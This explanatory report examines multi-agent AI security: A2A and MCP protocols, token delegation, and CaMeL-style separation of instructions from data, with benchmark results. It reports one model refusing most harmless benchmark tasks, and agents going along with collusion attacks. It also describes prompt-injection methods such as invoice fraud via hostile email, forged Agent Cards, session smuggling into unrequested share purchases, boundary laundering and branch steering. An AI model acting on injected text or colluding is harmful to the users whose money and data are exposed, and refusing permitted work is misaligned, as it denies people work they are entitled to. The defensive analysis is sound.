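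In Magentic-One, none of the 500 collusion cases ended in a refusal. In nearly all the failed attacks, the system went along with the attack but didn't complete it, often because one conspirator did its part and the other did not. The low success rates for collusion therefore don't show that honest agents noticed the plot, and more capable models might make fewer such mistakes. Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. One agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

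To measure the balance between safety and usefulness, Kavathekar and colleagues combine a safety score S with the share of harmless tasks completed, P:

effective robustness = 2 × S × P / (S + P)

A team that refuses everything scores zero, because P is zero. Safety depends heavily on the surrounding software, so a developer can't judge a team's safety by the model's score alone. Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 14 when agents took turns in the AutoGen framework and 91 in a similar arrangement in CrewAI, where it also completed more of the harmless tasks.

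### How far to rely on the model

The best argument for defending the model itself is that it can respond to situations nobody planned for. The policy check that Safin and colleagues tested needed a list of permitted actions, and much office work doesn't fit on such a list. A trained model can question any strange request, and a company gets this protection by switching models, without rebuilding its system. Training also stops most attacks in practice, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The model refused in most of the attempts to steal data from ChatGPT that the company knows of.

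The same document gives much of the case against relying on this training. Filters that try to separate hostile inputs from normal ones usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, just as a company caps the refunds that a customer-service worker can give. A trained agent may likewise lack the context to recognize that the caterer's change of bank is false.

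Any measured failure rate also applies only to the attackers in the test, and later attackers can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on this problem, includes a contest in which people attacked five defences across ten models. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. If an attacker already controls the payment agent, the other agents' suspicion makes no difference, because the payment agent can move the money itself. Designs such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text from changing the plan, don't depend on a model recognising the attack.

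Training is still useful when a hard limit backs it up. Suppose the office assistant receives 10,000 hostile emails in a year and 3.77% of them succeed against its trained model. An approved supplier list then has to block about 377 fraudulent payments. A person could investigate 377 blocked payments in a year, but probably not 10,000.

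## What agent communication protocols verify and what they leave open

Software that enforces an approved supplier list has to know which agent is making a request and on whose authority. Agents from different vendors or companies often pass this information through A2A or MCP. The Linux Foundation now hosts both standards, and its *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A.

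### One A2A exchange and one MCP tool call

Suppose an outside vendor now runs the retrieval agent, and the company's planner reaches it through A2A. Under version 1.0 of the specification, the exchange has five steps:

1. The planner's software downloads the vendor's Agent Card, a structured text file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements.
2. The company obtains a credential from the vendor by some route outside the protocol. The planner's software attaches it to every request.
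3. The planner sends a message asking for every invoice since Monday.
4. The retrieval agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has an ID and a state such as "working" or "completed". It can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
5. When the task is complete, the agent returns an artifact, A2A's name for a result. Here it contains the two invoice records.

A2A deliberately keeps the remote agent's tools, memory and reasoning private, which lets competing vendors work together. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the specification, points out that this privacy also prevents the planner from checking what the remote agent did with the task or how it arrived at the result.

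The payment agent connects to the bank through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, describes a shorter exchange. The payment agent's software requests a list of tools from the bank's server, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model picks the payment tool and fills in the supplier, account and amount. The server returns a result, marked as a success or an error, and the software adds it to the model's context.

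Both specifications distinguish between what developers must, should and may do. A developer with a good reason can skip a "should" and still comply. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Required in production | Required by OAuth, the login standard MCP uses, if the server adopts it |
| Identity | Servers must authenticate each request as their card specifies; clients should check the server's certificate | Depends on the optional authorisation rules |
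| Authorisation | Each server sets its own policy | Optional; servers that use it must reject tokens issued for other servers |
| Signing | Optional for Agent Cards; no standard signature for messages or results | No standard signature for calls or results |
| Human approval | Left to developers | Recommended for sensitive operations |

MCP servers must "sanitize" their outputs, and clients should validate results before passing them to a model. Following these rules could remove a hidden command but would not detect a false account number.

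### Four questions about one message

Suppose the vendor goes further than A2A requires and signs every result. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check, so a receiver can verify a message without being able to forge one. The retrieval agent is honest, but it has read the hostile email and returns the attacker's account number in the caterer's record. The planner's software could ask four questions about that record:

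| Question | What can answer it | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A credential, or a signature checked against a known key | The retrieval agent |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | An encrypted connection, or a signature over the contents | No |
| May the sender ask for this, or supply it? | An authorisation policy | Yes, finding invoices is its job |
| Where did the content come from? | A provenance record | An email from a stranger |

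The first three answers are correct, but the payment would still be fraudulent. Reliable delivery can also help the attacker. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports a test in which a legitimate A2A channel delivered hostile prompts complete and unmarked, so only the receiving agent's own defences could stop them.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested a design in which the planner's software turns the user's request into a list of requirements and signs it, and each receiving agent's software checks the signature. Signing protected the list from tampering between agents. The remaining unsafe actions, 11.2 percentage points, all came from errors already in the list when the software signed it. A filter that compared each requirement with the user's original words removed 10 of 149 items, but the study concludes that exact quotation isn't enough. A word-for-word copy of the caterer's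 email, for example, would still contain the wrong account number.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes a similar limit. If every protected action has to pass a verifier, an invalid proof can't get through, but an agent under an attacker's control can still sign a false claim that satisfies the policy. The study used synthetic tasks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real company.

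A signature from the original author would help with the fourth question. If the caterer signed its invoices with a key the company already had on file, a stranger's invoice would fail the check. The software would have to send the original invoice and the caterer's signature along with the retrieval agent's record, because the record is new text that the caterer never signed. An attacker would then need to steal the caterer's key or break into its accounts system, which is much harder than sending an email.

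### What a signed Agent Card proves

The planner relies on the Agent Card to decide where to send the user's data. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker forges a card identical to a trusted agent's except for the address.

Signing the card can prevent this. The publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the address. According to *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, a signature stays with the card when somebody stores it or passes it on through a directory, whereas encryption protects only a connection.

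The check is only as reliable as the client's source for the public key. A card can include a web address for downloading the key, but an attacker who replaces the card can also replace that address. Lotfi and colleagues list the question of which keys to trust as one of 11 weaknesses in A2A.

Even when checked with the right key, a signature shows only who published the card. The listed skills are the publisher's own claims, and A2A has no way to test them. A malicious agent could advertise payroll skills, receive a company's salary data and return invented figures without breaking the protocol's rules. Lotfi and colleagues suggest having an independent body sign statements about an agent's skills. This would give the company somebody to hold responsible, but the agent could still behave differently once it had the work.

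The card is also text that a model reads. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) examines cards whose descriptions contain hostile instructions for the planner choosing between agents. A valid signature on such a card would only confirm that the attacker wrote it. Eight of the paper's ten attack categories apply directly to MCP, because models read tool descriptions in much the same way.

### Narrowing a permission at each handover

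An agent's identity doesn't settle what it may do for a particular task. In the invoice run, the user has broad authority over the company's money, but the payment agent needs very little of it. A chain of permissions might look like this:

| Holder | Allowed actions | Spending limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Read the inbox and make any company payment | The bank's own limit | Until the company withdraws it |
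| Planner | Read emails since Monday and pay this week's invoices | £2,000 | 8 hours |
| Retrieval agent | Read emails since Monday | None | 15 minutes |
| Payment agent | Make one payment to the caterer's registered account | £1,150 | 10 minutes |

The printer's £480 would need a separate token. The chain follows the same rule as *DelegateGuard*, that a handover can narrow authority but never widen it. If A is the set of actions that the giver may take and R is the set that the recipient requests, the recipient gets

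A ∩ R

which contains only actions that are in both sets. The expiry time follows the same principle, so a ten-minute token issued five minutes before the planner's permission ends lasts only five minutes.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different organisations, puts this rule in the credential instead of looking up a policy each time an agent acts. According to the paper, a mistake in such a policy could widen an agent's access without anyone noticing.

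The rule doesn't limit totals. The planner could issue ten tokens of £1,150 each, all within its £2,000 limit, and together they would authorise £11,500. To prevent this, the bank or the token-issuing service has to keep a running total for the planner's permission and refuse any request that would take it over £2,000.

The bank's software also has to enforce the limit on arguments described earlier, by comparing the token with the account and amount in the call. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this for MCP. Before a tool runs, software sends a policy service the caller's identity, the action, the resource and the context, including the arguments.

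MCP's own rules can make it harder to keep an agent's access narrow. The specification recommends that clients ask only for the access they need at first. If a server later refuses a request for lack of permission, the client should ask for a new token that covers everything it had requested before plus the new permission. This avoids repeated logins, but an agent that does many jobs through one server can end up with a broad token. A company could prevent this buildup by starting each task with a new token.

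### What a stolen or misused token can do

MCP sends access tokens as bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. Suppose an attacker copies the payment agent's token from a log two minutes after the planner issued it. For the next eight minutes, the attacker can use it only to pay £1,150 to the caterer's registered account, a payment the company already planned to make. If the bank accepts the token only once and the attacker uses it first, the real payment agent's request will fail, and someone will have to investigate.

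A slightly looser token, one that named the caterer but let the caller supply the account number, would let the attacker take the £1,150. If the planner's token also let the caller supply the account number, the attacker could use it to take £2,000 at any time that day. The short lifetime helps if the theft is slow or the token sits in an old log, but software can use a stolen token in less than a second.

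MCP requires servers to reject tokens issued for other servers, which limits the damage from a stolen token. For example, a token stolen from a calendar server won't work on a bank's server. MCP also forbids servers from passing the tokens they receive on to other services.

A stronger protection is to tie the token to a private key that the agent keeps. The agent must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for agent authentication, would have each agent sign every request with its key. The protection fails if an attacker can also steal the key or make the agent sign the attacker's requests.

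None of these measures helps if the planner copied the account number from the retrieval agent's record instead of the supplier register. The payment agent's token would then be genuine but would authorise a fraudulent payment, like the validator's approval token in the earlier invoice example.

### Where A2A loses track of the requester

A chain of permissions is useful only if the last service in it can identify where the request began. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, so each agent can identify only the agent that called it. Lotfi and colleagues show how a malicious agent in the middle of the chain can exploit this.

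Suppose the vendor's retrieval agent passes part of the invoice search to an archive run by a third company, and the archive asks for a login. A2A lets the archive pause the task, and the request travels back through the retrieval agent and the planner to the user. The protocol doesn't identify the archive as the source, so the user sees a request from the planner and can't verify who needs the login or why. If the user sends the credential back along the chain, the retrieval agent can keep and reuse it.

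The A2A specification addresses part of this problem. Ghumare explains that credentials should go directly to the agent that asked for them, through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain can read them. But the user can do this only if they know which agent asked. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes another gap, which A2A's designers left deliberately: the specification doesn't define what a permission granted during a task covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it.

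Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain, with credentials tied to one recipient and one key. This would fix much of the weakness in Google's repository, where a comment carried the name of a trusted account but not of the outsider who had prompted it. It would not help in the ServiceNow case, because the original requester was a genuine administrator.

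They also found a gap in how A2A protects conversations. A2A groups related tasks under a context ID, and an agent can use what it learned in earlier tasks to answer later ones. The specification restricts access to tasks but doesn't give contexts an owner. If another customer of the same agent learned the ID, they could add a task to the first customer's conversation, receive an answer based on its history, and leave false information behind. Learning the ID may be difficult if it is long and random.

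These findings come from the text of the specification. The researchers used language models to turn it into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the map for attacks that no rule prevented, even with every optional safeguard switched on. The search produced 15 distinct candidates, and the researchers rejected 4 after reading the specification themselves. They used formal models to confirm three of the remaining 11, including the two described here, but did not attack any running system. The software could have missed flaws, since its reported accuracy score covers only the candidates it found. The committee that maintains A2A is working with the researchers on repairs.

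### Session smuggling

A long conversation gives a malicious agent time to influence its partner. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with two agents connected through A2A. The user talked to a financial assistant that could buy shares, and this assistant delegated news searches to a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

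In the first demonstration, the user asked for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant sent the financial assistant apparently harmless questions. The financial assistant's replies gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The research assistant then returned a normal news summary. Unit 42 could see the exchange in a developer's interface, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the summary.

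Unit 42 calls this "agent session smuggling". It blames trust between agents, not a flaw in A2A, which delivered every message correctly. It had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and it gives no success rates. The purchase also depended on the financial assistant being able to trade without asking the user, which is a questionable design choice. Unit 42 mainly recommends having the user confirm sensitive actions in a part of the application that no model controls, which would have stopped the purchase.

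Its other recommendations are less reliable. Signed Agent Cards would expose an impostor but not a properly identified agent that turned malicious, which the research assistant could have been. Software could also compare each message with the user's original request and stop the conversation if it drifts. That check could catch a share purchase during a request for news, but it could miss a false account number in a conversation about invoices because the number would be on topic.

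Limited evidence suggests that attacks over A2A are more likely to succeed when repeated. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt meant to extract sensitive information failed in all five trials when the attacker sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. The test is too small to give a useful success rate.

Unit 42 argues that MCP doesn't allow this kind of attack, because MCP servers generally handle each call separately and don't use AI models. The July 2026 specification weakens this argument by letting an MCP server respond to a call with a request for more input, after which the client sends the call again with the answers. In the specification's example, though, the user sees the request as a form, which makes hidden persuasion harder. A developer can also put a model behind an MCP server, and the client may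 be unable to detect it.

### Injections that cross from one protocol to another

Many systems use both protocols, so hostile text can enter through one and cause harm through the other. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report from October, describes security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's work on this problem. An injection enters one component and reaches the next as an ordinary request from a trusted component.

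*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes an attack in which the attacker gains access through one protocol, exploits the trust between that protocol and another, and reaches capabilities that only the second provides. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) followed in June as a draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards. Its central warning, quoted in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026), is that defences designed for each protocol in isolation "do not address movement that crosses protocol boundaries".

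The invoice fraud would follow this route if the retrieval agent read the inbox through MCP:

1. The mail server returns the hostile email as a normal MCP result.
2. The retrieval agent sends the planner an A2A artifact with the attacker's account number.
3. The planner sends the payment agent a new A2A message with that number.
4. The payment agent calls the bank's payment tool through MCP.

Even if every link is encrypted and every caller authenticated, the bank's log will record only a payment order from the right agent, and the mail server's log will record only that the right agent read an email. Neither log will connect the payment to the email. The name "protocol pivoting" is new, but the mechanism is the same boundary laundering as before. The work adds a practical reason to carry one provenance record across both protocols.

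Antipov also reports two flaws in individual MCP servers. One let an attacker use redirects to make Google's MCP Toolbox contact internal systems. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it. The other, in a Rapid7 server, scored 2.7. Both are ordinary software bugs that could let a misled agent reach more systems. They aren't evidence that anyone has used a pivoting attack against a real company.

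The July MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and, where they use authorisation, reject tokens issued for anyone else. Syed's draft therefore goes too far in claiming that MCP defines no binding security requirements. But the draft is right that these rules don't protect the crossing from one connection to another, because each applies to a single connection.

### When no single party sets the rules

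Inside one company, somebody can decide which agents may connect, what each may do and where the logs go. In September 2026, Nandy reported that four controls cut the overall success rate of attacks on a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%, across 14 routes of attack. The 4.2% is an average, so attacks by one route could still succeed often. If each route had the same number of attempts, one that worked 59% of the time would produce that average even if the other 13 never worked. Nandy tested only one system, so the same controls might do better or worse in another.

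When cooperating agents belong to different companies, no single company can impose all the controls. If a caterer's agent sends invoices to a company's planning agent, the caterer manages its agent's keys, software and logs. The company can refuse the agent's messages, but it can't inspect the agent's memory or make the caterer remove a poisoned entry. The two firms may also disagree about what an approval covers. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol doesn't include a standard directory of trustworthy agents, so each company has to build or buy its own.

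A malicious agent in a chain of agents can do a lot of damage even when its signatures are valid. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested networks in which agents pass work to one another without a central planner. With gpt-6.1-sol, two kinds of attack succeeded every time the task reached the malicious agent, because that agent could dictate the answer or rewrite the task. Attacks that corrupted only an intermediate result worked less often but were better disguised.

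*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a possible remedy on eight simulated organisations that used six different agent frameworks. It added checks on identity, trust, attestation (evidence about the agent itself) and policy one at a time, which is a sensible way to learn what each check contributes. But the scoring was weak. Some models returned empty replies, which the study may have scored as real answers, and four of the five judging models were also being tested.

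The proposals for closing these gaps are at an early stage. The AAuth and MCP security documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and no developer has to follow. Syed's draft expires on 3 December 2026. The AuthZen proposal, from a working group of the OpenID Foundation, was still a first draft in February. Companies that connect their agents before these proposals are finished have to set the missing rules in their own contracts and software. For the invoice run, the company could accept signed invoices from the caterer's agent automatically but require a phone call to a known number before changing the account it pays.

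## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data between agents

Phoning the caterer is a good safeguard because the answer doesn't depend on anything in the email. Some designs build a similar separation into the software. They keep outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do, rather than trying to detect hostile text. They also record where each value came from so that ordinary code can block a risky call. CaMeL, the best known of these designs, protects a single agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several agents can lack this protection even when each agent has it.

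### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads anything an outsider might have written. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker could take control of it at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, moves values between the two.

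If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names of the variables. A command hidden in the email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't delete the user's mail, because the only model that reads the email has no tools. Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer if ordinary code can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories, since a category name leaves no room for a new instruction.

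Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in passing text around can undo the protection. He also warned developers about feeding one model's output into another, because the output can carry the original attack. A system with a planner and tool agents constantly passes output between models in this way.

### CaMeL's program and labels

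The two-model pattern would not stop the invoice fraud. The privileged model would correctly plan to find the invoices, extract the account numbers and send the payments, but the quarantined model would extract the attacker's number from the false email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw. Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a way to track data.

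CaMeL's planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before the system opens any outside data. If the invoice assistant were a single agent, the program might look like this:

```
emails = search_inbox("invoice", since="Monday")
invoices = quarantined_model("List supplier, amount, account", emails)
for invoice in invoices:
    pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount, invoice.account)
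```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe a value and don't grant access. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels, so every account number in the example carries the inbox's label.

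Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. A policy for payments could require that the account number come from the supplier register. The caterer's new account number is labelled as coming from the inbox, so the interpreter would block the payment or ask the user, however convincing the email was.

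CaMeL's fixed program protects the control flow without hand-written rules, but protecting the data flow depends on people writing and maintaining policies, and on users reading approval requests before accepting them.

Policies can also block legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with policies off and 18 with them on. Some of the tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which strict policies are meant to prevent.

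### Three protected agents and one leak

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from a planner, a database agent and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. Each ran CaMeL without data policies and had its own planning model and quarantined model, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The attacker had left an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

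| Agent | What its planning model read | What its program did |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request | Got the applicants' details, had the quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into an order to the notification agent |
| Database agent | The planner's request for the details | Queried the database and returned the result |
| Notification agent | The planner's order, including the summary | Sent the summary to Julie on Slack and also emailed it to the attacker |

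The first two programs were the same with and without the attack, because neither planning model received the database's contents. The notification agent's program changed because CaMeL trusts the user's instruction, and a tool agent's "user" is the planner. When the planner's program inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, the attacker's text became part of a trusted instruction.

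This is boundary laundering, a term from Peters-Gill and colleagues. No agent broke CaMeL's rules, so an audit of each agent alone would have found nothing wrong. In OMNI-Leak, by contrast, the database agent itself had to misbehave.

### Why the separate guarantees do not add up

Control-flow integrity is the property that each agent keeps and the system loses. An agent or system has it if every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program, so it can contain branches. Outside data may determine which branch runs but must not add steps to the program.

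Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the loss is general for systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the top one takes orders from a single parent. They make what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

1. For any tool an agent has, some request would make the agent use it and report the result.
2. For any two tools, some request would make the agent use the first and then use the second with input that depends on the first result. Calling another agent counts as using a tool, and the two tools may be the same.

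Suppose one agent, say the retrieval agent, has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the system has other agents, the retrieval agent must have a parent or a child.

If the agent has a child agent, some request will make it read the untrusted text and then send the child an instruction based on that text. The child's planning model will treat that instruction as trusted.

A parent agent can ask another agent for text and then call it again with an instruction based on the first answer. In the invoice run, the planner might ask the retrieval agent for this week's invoices, then ask for earlier emails about them and paste in what it had received. The retrieval agent kept the hostile email away from its own planning model during the first call, but in the second call that model receives the email's text as part of its instructions.

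The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the second part of the assumption nearly amounts to letting a planner paste untrusted text into an instruction. The proof also moves quickly from an instruction that depends on untrusted data to a plan that depends on it. If the planner passes on only a number, the receiving agent may write the same plan whatever the number is. The result concerns what some request could cause, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often ordinary requests are dangerous. It does show that rearranging the same tools among agents won't solve the problem, so the developer has to restrict what agents can put in their instructions to one another.

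### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the design that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, restricts what an agent's planning model sees when another agent calls it. Each call has two arguments, a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message as an instruction but doesn't see the variables, which are named values. Its program can fetch them while running and pass them to tools or to the quarantined model.

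The interpreter does not let a message depend on the output of any tool, and it keeps labels attached to values that pass between agents.

The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. A tool agent's plan depends on the message it receives, the message depends only on the planner's program, and that program depends only on the user's request. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's program would therefore produce one large program that no outsider had influenced. The second rule lets one agent's policy take account of what another agent read.

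Single-agent CaMeL needs its labels only for data policies, but Multi-CaMeL needs them even without policies, because the interpreter otherwise couldn't determine whether a message contained a tool's output.

### The invoice run under multi-CaMeL

With separate agents, the planner's program might become:

```
records = retrieval_agent(
    message="Find invoices since Monday: supplier, amount, account.",
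    variables={})
for record in records:
    payment_agent(
        message="Pay the bill stored under 'invoice'.",
        variables={"invoice": record})
```

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden command to change the company's banking password. The command may remain in the record, but the payment agent's planning model never receives it, so the payment agent's program contains no step to change the password.

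The false change of bank details still works. The attacker's account number is stored in a variable, as any account number would be, and the payment agent pays it. A hostile email might also cause the retrieval agent's quarantined model to report a third invoice, and the loop would pay that too. Neither fraud violates control-flow integrity, because the program is written to pay whatever records come back.

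The company needs a data policy to stop them. Under the second rule, the account number reaches the payment agent with its inbox label, so a policy there can reject it.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. In the invoice run, this rule would also block the printer's genuine bill, because the £480 came from an email too. A more practical policy would take the account from the supplier register, accept an emailed amount up to a limit, and require a person to approve anything larger.

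Their system, CaMeLoT, also checks a plan before it runs. It turns a CaMeL program into a map of possible paths and tests each path against the rules. If a path fails, CaMeLoT sends it back to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. A plan to pay into account numbers found in the inbox could fail this check before any agent opened an email, and the planning model could rewrite it to use the register. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT for single-agent CaMeL.

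### Nine successful attacks against none

To measure how often boundary laundering happens, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. They kept its 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, which cover office work, Slack, banking and travel, and divided the tools in each area among two to four tool agents under a planner. Splitting the tools didn't make the tasks harder. Without attacks or defences, the five models' average success rate was about 68% on both benchmarks. This figure comes from the results for each model, which don't match the paper's printed averages of about 71%.

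Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each setting, with data policies switched off. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

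Individual CaMeL's 0.2% attack success rate comes to about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all by boundary laundering and all on two older models. In one attack, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The planner pasted the text of a website into its instructions to the Slack agent, which then also sent a malicious link to someone else.

The difference between nine successful attacks and zero is probably not luck. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and the runs were independent, the chance of all nine successes falling on one particular design would be 1 in 512 (0.5⁹). But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the designs would fare against real attackers. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail. An attacker who knew that a planner pasted web pages into its orders could write a page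 that read like the rest of an order. Tailored attacks did far better than standard ones in CAISI's tests on a single agent, and individual CaMeL's 0.2% could rise under them too.

Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that benchmarks can't show that no attack succeeds, so the argument about messages and variables is better evidence for multi-CaMeL's security. Better wording should help an attacker much less against multi-CaMeL, because a planning model never reads the attacker's text if the interpreter works correctly. An adaptive attacker would therefore try other routes, such as supplying false values, influencing which planned branch runs, or exploiting mistakes in the interpreter. MultiAgentDojo wasn't designed to test any of these, so its result of zero successful attacks is weak evidence about them.

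### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a planner directs four tool agents. They removed 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none / individual / multi | MultiAgentDojo: none / individual / multi |
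|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, individual CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A team that already accepts the lower scores from individual CaMeL would therefore lose little more by also protecting the messages between agents.

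That conclusion is less certain on MultiAgentDojo, where multi-CaMeL lowered every model's score further, by an average of 8.7 points. The 3.2-point average on AssetOpsBench comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1, which lost 16 points, while the gains and losses of the other four models nearly cancel out. With 112 tasks, most of the differences for individual models are within the margin of error. Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

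GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without added protection, and multi-CaMeL cut its completed tasks from 86.6% to 66.0%. Based on this benchmark alone, a company would leave multi-CaMeL off. The case for turning it on depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include and on how much harm a single successful attack would do.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before receiving any data. An ordinary agent that reads "invoice attached" in an email can open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The planning model also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it to all the tool descriptions.

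When a tool agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for other dates, and the planner's finished program used them anyway. In the invoice run, the program could pay last week's invoices again.

A completed task may not produce a useful result either. In the appendix, Peters-Gill and colleagues print a full run of the website task under multi-CaMeL. The planner's program praised the "clean design" of one site and the engaging posts on the other, but the planning model had written both comments before any agent opened either site. The attack failed and both people got feedback, though it wasn't based on their websites.

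### Letting outsiders choose between planned branches

Control-flow integrity still allows outside data to select which branch of a plan runs, and an attacker can exploit this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. The planning model had to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. One planned step was closing cookie notices. An attacker could put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent would follow its plan, click on the notice and land on the attacker's website.

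Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection the fixed plan gave in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Branch steering succeeded in 87.8% of 74 attacks against this version of CaMeL and 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so the plan made almost no difference. The result doesn't apply directly to CaMeL with data policies, which Foerster and colleagues had left out because a click at a point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

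A plan with enough branches can become meaningless for text-based agents too. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's text determined which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies off, even though the agent still had control-flow integrity by the formal definition.

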